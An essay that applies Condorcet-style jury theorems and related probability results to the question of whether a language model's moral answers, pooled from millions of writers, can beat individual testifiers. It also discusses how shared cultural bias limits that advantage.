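# Jury Theorems and Aggregated Moral Testimony: Can a Language Model Judge Better Than the People It Learned From?

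## What jury theorems say and how they might apply to a language model

A jury theorem relates a group's chance of reaching a correct majority verdict to the group's size and its members' qualities. The French mathematician and philosopher the Marquis de Condorcet published the first one in 1785. He showed that a large group can be very reliable when it votes, even if each member is only somewhat reliable. Political philosophers have since used jury theorems mostly to argue about the merits of democracy. The same mathematics is also relevant to other ways of pooling opinions, including the training of language models, which learn from a huge body of writing that contains a vast number of moral claims.

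Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to read her teenage son's private messages. The model replies that it usually would be, unless she has serious grounds to fear for his safety. It learned from the writing of millions of people, including advice columnists, novelists, theologians, and parents arguing on forums. If she had asked one of them, chosen at random, she would have received a single piece of moral testimony, meaning one person's statement that something is right or wrong, taken as evidence about whether it is. Should she trust the model's answer more than that one writer's?

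Many people are in her position. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and one in ten reported using chatbots for emotional support. Newsday reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined a million conversations and found that about 6% of its users came for "personal guidance". Neither figure measures moral questions specifically, though it is hard to advise someone about a marriage or a job without answering some.

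### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. He assumed that members are independent, meaning that knowing whether one member is right gives no information about whether another is. He also assumed that every member has the same competence, or probability of judging the question correctly, and that it is above one half. It follows that larger groups are more likely to be right than smaller ones, and that a group's chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows without limit. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call these the growing-reliability thesis and the infallibility thesis. They defend growing reliability but reject infallibility for almost all real applications, because real voters share evidence and influences.

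The chance of a correct majority can be worked out exactly. Write p for competence and n for the number of voters, with n odd to avoid ties. Then

P(n) = Σ C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^(n − h)

where h is the number of correct votes and the sum runs over every h from m to n. Here m = (n + 1)/2 is the smallest possible majority, and C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose which h of the n members are right. Take three voters with competence 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than any one of them. The table gives the result for larger groups and other levels of competence.

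| Voters | Competence 0.4 | Competence 0.51 | Competence 0.6 | Competence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 101 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |
| 10,001 | below 0.01 | 0.98 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

As a group grows, its majority's accuracy approaches certainty quickly if each member is right 60% of the time, but slowly if each is right only slightly more than half the time. A group whose members are right 51% of the time needs about ten thousand people to match the accuracy of 101 people who are right 60% of the time.

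The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the result by comparing each vote, under Condorcet's premises, to a toss of the same coin, weighted towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes settles near p, the probability that each vote is correct, as the votes accumulate. If p is 0.6, the share settles near 60%, which is a majority.

That accounts for near-certainty in very large groups. Adding two voters also helps at every step along the way. When two people join a group of n voters, where n is odd, they can change the verdict only if the majority leads by one vote and both newcomers side with the minority. The probability that they correct a wrong verdict, minus the probability that they overturn a right one, is C(n, m) · (p(1 − p))^m · (2p − 1), where m = (n + 1)/2. For a single voter with competence 0.6, this gain is 0.24 ×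 0.2 = 0.048, which raises the group's accuracy from 0.600 to 0.648.

The last factor, 2p − 1, is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below, so the newcomers make the majority more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) states that as the group grows, the majority's reliability rises towards certainty if p is above one half, falls towards zero if p is below, and stays at one half if p equals one half. A hundred and one people with competence 0.4 reach the wrong verdict about 98 times in a hundred. The size of a crowd is therefore a reason to trust it only if we already have grounds for thinking that its members are right more often than not on the question at hand.

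Real voters also differ in competence, and only part of the theorem still holds when they do. Grofman and his co-authors report that the majority of a very large group is still almost certain to be right if the group's average competence is above one half. But adding members no longer always helps, since a much weaker newcomer can make a good group less accurate. A small group's majority can also be wrong more often than right even when average competence is above one half. If one member is always right and two are each right 28% of the time, their average competence is 0.52, but their majority is right only 48% of the time. The large-group result is the relevant one for a pool of millions of writers, so wide differences in competence weaken the analogy less than one might fear.

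In 2001, Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the theorem to questions with more than two options, where the option with the most votes wins. Each voter then needs only to be more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With three options, for example, the theorem still holds if each voter has a 0.4 chance of choosing the correct option and a 0.3 chance of choosing each wrong one. If each voter instead has a 0.6 chance of choosing the same wrong option, a large crowd will almost certainly choose it too.

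### The parallel for averaged estimates

Some moral judgments are matters of degree, such as how bad an act is or how much of their income a person ought to give away. The natural way to pool these judgments is to average them. The classic example comes from a livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors guessed what an ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed. The statistician Francis Galton analysed 787 of their guesses in 1907. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, returned to Galton's worksheets and corrected several errors in the published figures. The median guess was 1,208 pounds, and the mean guess was 1,197 pounds, the same as the true weight.

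To see why this can happen, split each guess into the truth, plus a bias that all the guessers share, plus an error peculiar to the one guesser. Averaging leaves the truth and the shared bias untouched and shrinks only the individual errors. If those errors are independent and have a standard deviation of s, the average of n of them has a standard deviation of s divided by the square root of n. The expected squared error of the crowd's average is then

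b² + s²/n

where b is the shared bias. Wallis quotes a standard deviation of about 62 pounds for the ox guesses, so with 787 independent guessers the second term corresponds to an error of roughly 2 pounds. The first term does not contain n at all. If the light in the showground had made the ox look 50 pounds heavier to everybody, the average would have been about 50 pounds too high, and another million guessers would not have helped.

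The result here thus requires freedom from shared bias, just as Condorcet's theorem requires competence above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the condition essential and also "suspicious". The Plymouth competition was favourable to meeting it because the entrance fee discouraged jokers, the prize rewarded care, and some of the competitors were butchers and farmers who judged cattle for a living. People who post moral opinions online usually face no such fee or prize, and their opinions can't be checked on a set of scales.

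### From a writer's belief to a model's verdict

In an election, each person forms one judgment and casts one vote, and someone counts the votes. The route from people's moral beliefs to a model's reply has more steps, and the analogy with a vote can fail at any of them. A person holds a belief and may publish it. If they do, the claim takes up some share of the training text (the web pages, books and other writing from which the model learns). Training turns that share into probabilities, which yield a verdict after further training.

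People do not publish their beliefs evenly. Few write down what everyone around them takes for granted, while those with a grievance write a great deal. Some moral sentences are not testimony at all, as when a novelist gives a villain a defence of cruelty that she herself finds revolting. Suppose that 60% of people judge some question correctly, and that the 40% who are mistaken write about it three times as often. The correct answer then makes up 0.6 out of 0.6 + 1.2, or one third, of the published claims, even though most people are right. The imbalance could also run the other way, if those who have thought hardest about a matter write most about it. Copying distorts the proportions further, because an article that a thousand sites reprint can count a thousand times, and developers change the proportions again when they remove duplicates and filter out pages.

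The model then learns from this text during pretraining, in which it predicts each next word, or fragment of a word. The developer adjusts the model's internal settings to reduce a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. In the simplest case, if 70 out of 100 passages continue a certain phrase with "wrong" and 30 with "fine", the average penalty is lowest when the model gives the two words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, matching their frequencies in the text.

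Whether the user benefits from pooling depends on how the chatbot chooses its answer. If it draws an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, she hears "wrong" seven times in ten, which is no better than picking one passage at random. Condorcet's theorem applies only if the chatbot always gives the most probable answer, because she then gets the majority verdict.

Models can also do more than count how often each answer appears. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models tend to prefer the correct answer even when their training text contradicts itself. Its experiments used mathematical problems that appeared with both correct and incorrect solutions. In the main set, each problem appeared once in each form, so a model that merely reproduced frequencies would score one half. The paper also identifies a flaw in the usual test, which compares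 the correct answer with a single wrong one. If half the text is correct and the errors take N different forms, a model that only tracks frequency gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error only 0.5/N, so it passes every comparison without any grasp of the truth. The jury theorem for several options describes the same effect, in which the correct answer can win with no more than half the votes because the errors are scattered.

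One reason a model might do more than count claims is that errors cluster. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examined news articles in which annotators had labelled whether each mention of an event was true. About 2.1% of the mentions were certainly false. If falsehoods were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the observed rate was about 0.09%, twice as high. A model that picks up whether a page is reliable can therefore predict its next claim better than a model that treats every claim alike. In effect, it gives reliable pages more weight, which would improve on giving each claim one vote. The benefit is less certain for moral claims, because it depends on mistakes clustering in places that can be recognised by their other mistakes. If careful and well-informed writers shared a moral error,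 there would be no such mistakes to identify it by.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, a 2026 paper, offers some direct evidence of how models handle conventional wisdom. It gave models examples of obviously true and obviously false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tested them on common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that tracks what sounds true does badly on such a test. Models did not improve steadily over pretraining but moved back and forth between following truth and following plausibility. The claims were factual, but a moral question on which received opinion is mistaken has the same structure.

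In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples, ratings of its answers or written principles. *Value Drifts* (2025) traced how models' stances on value-laden questions changed during this stage. Fine-tuning on example answers largely set the models' final values. Training on people's preferences between pairs of answers changed those values little with commonly used datasets, because the preferred and rejected answers expressed nearly the same values. The models' values did shift when the researchers built datasets with a wider gap. In the jury analogy, a small group can change the result after the votes are counted, so the answer about the teenager's messages may owe as much to the people who wrote and selected the examples as to the millions who wrote the original text.

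### Whom the pooled verdict would have to beat

The claim that a model outperforms individuals can mean three very different things: that it beats the average testifier, the best testifier or a relevant expert. Only the first follows directly from Condorcet's theorem. If the woman would otherwise ask a random writer with competence 0.6, a majority of 101 independent writers is clearly the better guide.

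Beating the best testifier is harder. Three people with competences of 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60 have a majority that is right 71.9% of the time, slightly more often than the best of them. Feld and Grofman, in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, show that a group can be more accurate than one person even when none of the added members is as good as that person. But if the middle competence is 0.55 instead of 0.65, the majority is right only 67.3% of the time, less often than its best member. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give a case with two members at 0.9 and three at 0.6. A simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either strong member alone. A weighted vote that follows the strong members when they agree, and the majority of the other three when they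 don't, is right 92.7% of the time. But a group can defer to its best member or weight its votes by competence only if it knows who is good.

The testifiers may not include a relevant expert, but enough of them might match one by majority vote. If a clinical ethicist judges questions of a certain kind correctly 90% of the time, it would take about 40 independent people who are each right 60% of the time to match her. The binomial formula gives an accuracy of 0.898 for 39 voters and 0.903 for 41. An approximate formula in Grofman and colleagues for trading group size against competence gives about 43 voters. If each voter is right only 51% of the time, the number rises to roughly 4,100. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of people whose writing goes into a language model, which makes the case for pooled moral testimony look so strong. But both assume full independence. Under theorems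 that allow for common causes, such as a shared upbringing or religion, adding voters may never bring a crowd up to the expert's level.

### A correct answer that does not depend on the vote

Every comparison so far depends on there being a correct answer. Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind jury theorems. The theorems require only that the correct alternative be fixed before the vote and not change with the number of voters or how they deliberate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even constructivism about morality, the view that people in some sense make moral facts, can meet this requirement, as long as people make those facts before they vote. Philosophers disagree about whether moral questions have correct answers even in this sense.

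The voters must also be answering the same question, as jurors do when they hear a case. The writers behind the chatbot's reply were thinking of different sons, one aged twelve and another seventeen, one merely secretive and another in contact with a dealer, and some of them meant "unwise" when they wrote "wrong". Counting their claims together mixes votes on many questions, and the writers may be more competent on some than on others.

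Shapley and Grofman suggest applying the theorem where no independent answer exists by defining the correct choice as the one that a majority of an infinitely large population would make. The theorem then describes sampling, since a larger poll better predicts what the whole population thinks. A model that did well by this measure could accurately tell the woman whether most people disapprove of reading a son's messages, but she had asked whether it was wrong.

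## The case that pooled moral testimony beats individual testifiers

Optimists about pooled testimony hold that the number of people who disapprove of something can be very good evidence that it is wrong, though it doesn't settle the question. Their argument starts from how individual moral judgments go wrong. A father who has just caught his son stealing may be too quick to approve of reading the boy's messages. A woman whose mother once read her diary aloud may be too quick to condemn it. Someone else answers differently because the question uses the word "spying" instead of "checking". These influences push people in different directions. But each relevant consideration, such as the boy's interest in privacy or the danger he may be in, pushes everyone who notices it the same way.

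The philosopher Gunnar Björnsson, in *Experimental philosophy and moral responsibility*, uses the word "noise" for influences that do not track the truth. Over many independent judgments, noise cancels out, while the few judgments guided by the truth all favor the same answer. Suppose that one person in ten sees the right answer and the other nine in effect toss a coin. A person chosen at random is then right with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Among ten thousand such people, about a thousand vote correctly because they see the answer. The nine thousand coin-tossers split almost evenly, with a typical lead of about 95 votes for one side, far too few to overturn a lead of a thousand. Among ten people, the coin-tossers' typical lead is three votes, enough to outvote the one person who sees the answer. The philosopher Neil Levy has defended a related view, that the number of people who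 publicly voice a moral claim is itself evidence for it.

### What a majority is worth as evidence

Condorcet's theorem gives the probability, before anyone votes, that the majority will be right. But someone who consults pooled testimony already has the result and wants to know how likely it is to be correct.

Suppose that h people say it is wrong to read the messages, k people say it is fine, and h is the larger number. They judge independently, and each has competence p whichever answer is correct. If "wrong" is correct, then h people are right and k are mistaken, and the probability of exactly this split is C(n, h) · p^h · (1 − p)^k, where n is the total number of people. If "fine" is correct, then h people are mistaken and k are right, and the probability is C(n, h) · (1 − p)^h · p^k. Dividing one by the other leaves

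(p / (1 − p))^(h − k)

Under Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each vote for the majority's answer multiplies the starting odds that the majority is right by p/(1 − p), and each dissenting vote divides them by it. Together, the votes multiply the starting odds by p/(1 − p) raised to the power of the margin, which is the number of votes for the majority's answer minus the number for the other. If the two answers began equally likely, the result of raising p/(1 − p) to that power is itself the odds that the majority is right.

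Björnsson gives two examples. In the first, 61 of 100 judges agree and each has competence 0.55. The margin is 22, so the odds that the majority is right are (0.55/0.45)^22, or about 83 to 1, which is a probability of 0.988. In the second, 605 of 1,000 judges agree and each has competence 0.505. The margin is 210, so the odds are about 67 to 1 and the probability is 0.985. Björnsson puts both probabilities at over 0.99, which is slightly high, but a large enough margin is still nearly conclusive even when each judge is barely better than chance.

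On these assumptions, the size of the crowd and the percentage in the majority make no difference once we know the margin. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a jury of 12 that votes unanimously with a jury of 1,000 that splits 507 to 493. The near-even split is stronger evidence because its margin is 14, while the unanimous jury's is 12. List also points out that Condorcet's version of the formula left out the prior odds, which matter when one answer looked unlikely from the start. The table shows the margin needed to make the majority's answer 99% likely.

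| Competence of each person | Margin needed if the answers began equally likely | Margin needed if the majority's answer began at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 230 | 377 |
| 0.51 | 115 | 189 |
| 0.55 | 23 | 38 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.7 | 6 | 9 |

James Hawthorne's *Voting in Search of the Public Good* considers what outvoted people should believe. A voter who gave a proposal a 5% chance of being the better one, and then learns that 519 of 1,000 voters with competence 0.55 supported it, should become 99% confident in it. Hawthorne compares voters to climbers in fog, each with a partial view of the route from a different spot. A climber gains nothing by insisting on her own view if it leads the party over a cliff. By this analogy, a single moral testifier has only one climber's partial view.

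### The conditions for trusting the crowd

Björnsson lists five conditions on which the strength of this inference depends:

- Neither answer is so much more likely beforehand that we should discount the people who give the other one.
- People's chances of being right are independent. If everyone leans on the same piece of evidence, their agreement is worth no more than that evidence.
- People are at least somewhat better than chance on this particular question.
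- The question has one correct answer, whoever is answering.
- A large enough majority favours one side.

The argument requires that people be competent, but Björnsson thinks we can presume this without already knowing the right answers. We can often tell that people have the capacities a question calls for, and this supports a presumption that they do better than chance unless we find a specific reason to doubt it. Even frequent mistakes need not defeat the presumption, as long as they are as likely to favour one answer as the other.

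The margin formula also assumes that people are equally good at recognising either answer, which may well be false of moral judgment. Suppose people are quick to condemn unfamiliar conduct, so that three-quarters condemn it when it is wrong and half condemn it even when it is harmless. If 58 of 100 independent people condemn some unfamiliar act, the majority is against it, but 58 is much closer to the 50 we would expect for a harmless act than to the 75 we would expect for a wrong one. With even prior odds, the odds are now about 270 to 1 that the act is harmless. Björnsson uses the same numbers in a case about free will, where the minority's view is very probably correct. A reader of moral testimony therefore needs to know how often people would condemn the act if it were harmless, as well as how many condemn it.

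Björnsson is mostly sceptical when he applies this to whether people can be morally responsible if earlier events determine everything they do. The question is hard, people divide fairly evenly on it, and they probably draw on much the same evidence. An optimist can reply that whether to read a teenager's messages is a more familiar question, and that most adults have some experience of family life to guide them. That reply is fair for many everyday questions, but weaker for those people find hard enough to take to a chatbot.

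### How far the assumptions can weaken

Hawthorne shows that the crowd can do well without full independence or equal competence. His more general theorem uses three quantities: the average competence r, the spread s² of individual competences around that average, and the average covariance. Covariance measures how much more often two people are right together than they would be if they judged independently. The variance of the share of correct votes is then

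σ² = r(1 − r)/n − s²/n + ((n − 1)/n) · cov

If the expected share of correct votes, r, is above one half, the majority is right with a probability of at least 1/(1 + σ²/(r − ½)²). The majority errs only if the actual share falls below one half, which is unlikely when its variance, σ², is small. With a million writers whose average competence is only 0.505 and whose votes have no covariance, the majority is right with a probability of at least 0.99, however the votes are otherwise distributed. Variation in competence, s², helps because it reduces σ².

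Some covariance does surprisingly little harm. Hawthorne supposes that each voter's judgments correlate with those of eighteen others, at half the maximum possible strength. The group then does as well as an independent group one-tenth its size, so a million writers would judge as well as a hundred thousand independent ones. The loss is this small because each person's judgments correlate with those of only eighteen others. A religion or a famous book correlates the judgments of millions, and the last term of the formula then does not shrink as the crowd grows.

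Independence also does not require people to form their opinions in isolation. Hawthorne imagines a hammer striking a box of a thousand pennies. The pennies bend as they press against one another, so each one's chance of landing heads depends on its neighbours. Yet when someone tosses them afterwards, the result for one penny does not influence the result for another. Similarly, parents who argue with one another and read the same advice columns can still judge independently, as long as each finally decides for herself and does not simply side with her group. This answers the complaint that jury theorems apply only to people who never talk. But a bad influence can still lead most people to the wrong judgment, just as a hammer that bends most of the pennies towards tails makes most of them come up tails, even though the tosses remain independent.

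Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann have made the broadest use of the idea that a slight edge over chance is enough. In *An epistemic theory of democracy*, they propose ways of interpreting independence and competence so that jury theorems apply to real electorates. In a separate paper, they ask how much better the members of a small, well-informed group would have to be to make up for having fewer votes. This trade-off favours a model that has learned from millions of writers over a panel of wise advisers if the writers have that slight edge, which critics dispute on moral questions.

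Talbot (2014), in *Why so negative*, applies similar tools to philosophers' intuitions, their immediate judgments about cases and principles. Some critics had argued from experimental research that philosophers should not rely on such intuitions. Talbot replies that rigorous probabilistic methods can show what we may learn from them under various conditions. One method starts with a range of possible values for competence, weighted by their prior plausibility, and revises the weights as the intuitions come in. Others allow for a chance that one person's intuition influences another's. He concludes that relying on intuitions makes sense in a broad range of situations, and that we are quite plausibly in one of them. If he is right, people who doubt pooled moral intuitions must show how much bias or copying there is, not just that either is possible. Björnsson, who draws on Talbot's work, is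 less confident about independence even among professional philosophers, because they have largely the same arguments and examples in front of them.

### More cases than any one person

The popular version of this argument for AI appeals to how much a model has read. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the computer scientist Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart says language models have "a superhuman ability to evaluate moral situations". He argues that a person can learn from only so many books and social experiences, while a model has learned from much of the internet. He concludes that models reason about morality far better than the average human.

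Hagendorff's argument differs from Condorcet's because it relies on one judge having more material to learn from, rather than on more people contributing verdicts. The woman's sister may know two families in which a parent read a child's messages. The training text contains thousands of such stories, including some in which the parent discovered a dealer and others in which the son stopped speaking to his mother. These stories are useful evidence about what tends to happen even if nobody in them is a good judge of right and wrong. A judge who has absorbed them all could give better advice than any single storyteller, even if most storytellers draw the wrong moral from what happened to them. But this works only if the model weighs the stories well, which no jury theorem guarantees.

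The article cites two studies in support, both comparing a model's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist column for the New York Times Magazine. In one, by a team that included Christian Terwiesch of the Wharton School, university students, ethical experts and 100 people recruited online saw no significant difference in value between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. In the other, by Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues, 900 online raters judged GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

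These are impressive results against a much stronger opponent than the average person, but they support the pooling argument only indirectly. The study measured quality by raters' opinions, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that crowd workers' quick impressions are a better guide than Appiah's long and earnest thought. Terwiesch himself thinks GPT-4 had learned to imitate Appiah, since it had been trained on many of his earlier columns, though not on the dilemmas in the test. If so, its success shows that the training text contains good advice, but not that millions of ordinary opinions add up to good advice.

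### Agreement as a sign of competence

People who consult a crowd seldom know how competent its members are. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier argue in *How wise is the crowd* that agreement among the members can be a clue. In a large group whose members vote independently, the share of correct votes is close to the group's average competence, so a larger majority suggests a more competent group.

They tested the idea in simulations with almost 100,000 artificial judges, whose competence ranged from chance level to perfect. The judges chose among three options in groups of 3 to 100. Answers chosen by a larger share of the group were correct more often, and the judges who gave them were more competent on average. Agreement was always a better guide to the answer's correctness than to the judges' competence, since a dissenter in a group of about equally competent judges has probably just been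 unlucky.

Their six experiments, with 1,197 participants in the UK, tested whether people reason this way. In one, participants saw numerical estimates from players they knew nothing about. They rated the players' competence at 4.75 on a seven-point scale when the estimates clustered together and at 3.52 when they were scattered. Participants only partly discounted suspicious agreement. In an experiment with stock forecasts, clustering raised the perceived accuracy of independent experts by 1.88 points, and it still raised perceived accuracy by 0.89 points when all the experts had invested in the stock and stood to gain if people believed the forecast. People who learn that "everyone agrees" on a moral matter may be similarly slow to ask why.

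The simulations are limited in a way that matters for moral testimony. No simulated judge was worse than chance or shared a bias with the others, so the judges could agree on a wrong answer only through bad luck, which becomes rare as groups grow. The simulations show that agreement indicates competence when nothing has misled the group as a whole, but we cannot use them to tell whether something has.

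### What the share of votes reveals

In *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, Goodin and Estlund (2004) reason backwards from the result of a vote to the voters' competence. If a large, independent electorate splits 60 to 40, the voters' average probability of being right must be close to either 0.6 or 0.4. The majority is almost certainly right in the first case and almost certainly wrong in the second. The votes alone cannot distinguish the two cases, because both would produce the same split.

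Uncertainty about competence limits the margin formula, which takes competence as known. Suppose someone has no prior view about the answer to a question, and thinks it nine times as plausible that people have competence 0.6 on it as that they have competence 0.4. If she learns that the vote split 60% to 40%, she should be 90% confident in the majority, whether a thousand people voted or a million. A larger crowd removes the uncertainty that comes from chance, but not her doubt about competence. Such doubt also explains why a landslide can be more persuasive than a narrow win with the same margin in votes. A charitable observer may find it incredible that people are right only 30% of the time, but will find a competence of 0.499 about as easy to believe as 0.501.

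The same reasoning exposes a problem in Björnsson's larger example. A thousand independent judges with competence 0.505 should cast about 505 correct votes, and the chance of 605 or more correct votes is less than one in a billion. Anyone who saw 605 votes on one side should conclude that competence is further from 0.5 than 0.505 is, or that the judges are not independent. If they are independent and better than chance, the majority is even more likely to be right than the formula implies, but if they have copied one another, the formula does not apply.

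Near-unanimity could mean that voters are almost always right about a matter or almost always wrong. Goodin and Estlund find both incredible in the case of the US Senate's 1964 vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised military force in Vietnam and which only two senators opposed. They argue that the senators most likely relied on the same biased source, President Johnson's account of events.

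Suppose that 95% of the writers in a model's training text condemn reading a teenager's messages. If the writers were independent and each had competence 0.6, the margin formula would turn 950 votes out of 1,000 into odds of more than 10^158 to 1 that they are right. But such writers would almost never agree this strongly. Either the writers judge this kind of question correctly about 95% of the time, or a common cause, such as a shared upbringing or a popular advice book, has led most of them to the same answer. In the second case, the answer may still be correct, but the number of writers who repeat it is a poor measure of the evidence for it. We cannot tell which explanation is right from the share alone, without knowing how the writers came by their opinions.

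## Why pooling can harden shared cultural error

Sceptics about pooled testimony argue that a shared culture can lead people to the same moral mistakes. Most people who have written about whether a parent may read a teenager's messages grew up with similar ideas about the role of parents and what children may keep private, so most of them will be right or wrong together. If they are wrong, adding more writers will only make the wrong answer look better supported. The sceptics accept Condorcet's mathematics, but they doubt that people who share a culture ever meet both of his premises at once, that they judge independently and that each is more likely to be right than wrong.

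### Correlation without copying

People's opinions can be correlated even when nobody copies anybody. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) give an example in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*. Towards the end of 2007, as American house prices start to fall, a government asks a panel of economists whether a recession is coming, and it prevents them from communicating. Their answers are still correlated, because they all read the same published figures, which make the banks look healthier than they are, and interpret them with the same faulty theory. Even weather that gave everyone a headache could spoil all their forecasts at once. If one economist fails to see the recession coming, something has probably misled him, and it has probably misled the others too.

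Each of these influences is a common cause, meaning it shapes many people's judgments at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes shared evidence, shared ways of seeing a question (such as a common language or set of concepts), and shared conditions unrelated to the question, such as noise. Shared ways of seeing are probably the most important for moral opinion. A man raised to think of a child's belongings as the parents' property will not see opening the child's messages as an intrusion that needs an excuse. Neither will neighbours with the same upbringing, even if they have never discussed it.

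The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a principle for handling such correlations. If things that do not affect one another occur together more often than chance predicts, they have a common cause, and the association disappears once we hold that cause fixed. Suppose we already know how misleading the bank figures are, and everything else that influenced more than one economist. Learning that one economist was wrong then gives us no further information about whether another was. Their judgments are conditionally independent, meaning independent given the common causes.

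### The dilemma

We can preserve Condorcet's independence premise by considering one question at a time, with its common causes fixed, instead of averaging over questions of all sorts. But doing so undermines his other premise, that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Jurors may judge most trials correctly, yet they will do badly when an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on the security film. Dietrich and Spiekermann use this case in their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems* and remark that a juror might get it right only by not paying attention.

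A question is misleading when common causes push most people towards the wrong answer, so that their competence, or chance of answering correctly, is below one half. If we average over all questions, people are plausibly right more often than not, but their judgments are correlated. If we hold the common causes fixed, their judgments are independent, but on some questions people are probably wrong more often than not. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that Condorcet's two premises, independence and competence, are not justified together, however much or little we hold fixed.

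Systematic error can persist because people often don't know which questions mislead them, and without knowing that they can't correct their errors by reversing their judgments. The recession showed economists that their 2007 judgments were wrong, but no comparable event shows a culture that it has the wrong view of children's privacy. A question can mislead the majority even if some people always answer it correctly. Owen, Grofman and Feld show in *Proving a distribution-free generalization of the Condorcet jury theorem* that the majority of a large group with unequal competence is almost certain to be wrong if average competence is below one half. If a fifth of writers always see the right answer and the rest find it a quarter of the time, average competence is 0.4, and in a large group the fifth will almost certainly be outvoted.

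### A crowd with some misleading questions

Suppose each person is right with probability 0.7 on 70% of moral questions and with probability 0.3 on the other 30%. Within each kind of question, people judge independently. One person's overall chance of being right is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The table shows how often a majority is right.

| Voters | On the 70% of favourable questions | On the 30% of misleading questions | Over all questions |
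|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| 101 | above 0.99 | below 0.01 | 0.70 |

With an average competence of 0.58, a large crowd would be almost infallible if its members' judgments were independent. In this example its accuracy never exceeds 0.70, because the judgments are correlated. If we learn that one person judged a question correctly, the question is more likely to be a favourable one, so the chance that the next person is correct rises from 0.58 to 0.64. If we learn that the first person was wrong, that chance falls to 0.50.

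The example is a case of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem, which Dietrich and Spiekermann proved. The theorem assumes that people judge independently once we fix the common causes, and that their competence tends to exceed one half. The second premise allows competence to fall below one half on some questions. It requires only that, for any amount, competence exceed one half by that amount at least as often as it falls short by the same amount. For example, a competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as one of 0.3. The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same competence on any given question.

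It follows that larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, but that their accuracy approaches a limit, which is

P(competence above ½) + ½ · P(competence exactly ½)

where the probabilities range over the questions a group might face. By the law of large numbers, a huge crowd is right on every favourable question and wrong on every misleading one. On a neutral question, where each person in effect tosses a coin, the crowd's verdict is a coin toss too. In the example there are no neutral questions, so the limit is 0.70. Dietrich and Spiekermann also draw a more gradual distribution, in which competence is 1 on a tenth of problems, 0.8 on a fifth, 0.6 on 35%, 0.4 on a fifth, 0.2 on a tenth and 0 on the rest. One person is then right 57% of the time on average, and a huge crowd 65%.

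Past a certain size, a crowd stops getting more accurate because new members bring no new information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with doctors who each run a fresh test on the same patient. If the errors in the tests had no common source, enough tests would settle the diagnosis. But if something about the patient's body makes every test unreliable, more tests will not help. Another thousand parents writing about privacy mostly offer further interpretations of the same considerations, under the same influences.

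Larger groups can also do worse than a single person if competence does not tend to exceed one half. Dietrich and Spiekermann suppose that half of all problems are easy, with competence 0.99, and half are difficult, with competence 0.49. One person is right 74% of the time, a group of 101 about 71%, and a group of 10,001 about 51%, with a limit of 50% as the group grows. A large crowd gains almost nothing on the easy problems, which one person would usually get right anyway, and is almost certain to be wrong on the difficult ones, which one person gets right nearly half the time. Moral questions might be like this. Almost everyone knows that it is wrong to torture a cat for amusement, so people have little need to ask a crowd about it. If people are slightly worse than chance on the moral questions that do trouble them, they would do better to ask one person than to follow the majority of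 a large crowd.

### What happens to the minority who were right

On the assumptions of the 70/30 example, the woman with the teenage son has good reason to prefer the majority's verdict to one writer's, since it gives her a 70% chance of a correct answer instead of 58%. But the gain comes entirely from the favourable questions. On the misleading ones, one person has a 30% chance of being right, a group of eleven has about an 8% chance, and a huge crowd has almost none.

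Suppose a thousand people ask about a misleading question, and each consults one writer at random. About 300 of them hear the right answer. If they all consult a model that reports the majority's view, none of them do. On a favourable question, all thousand hear the right answer from the model, instead of 700. Averaged over all questions, pooling gives 120 more people in every thousand the right answer, but on the questions that most people get wrong, it eliminates the minority who would otherwise have heard the right answer.

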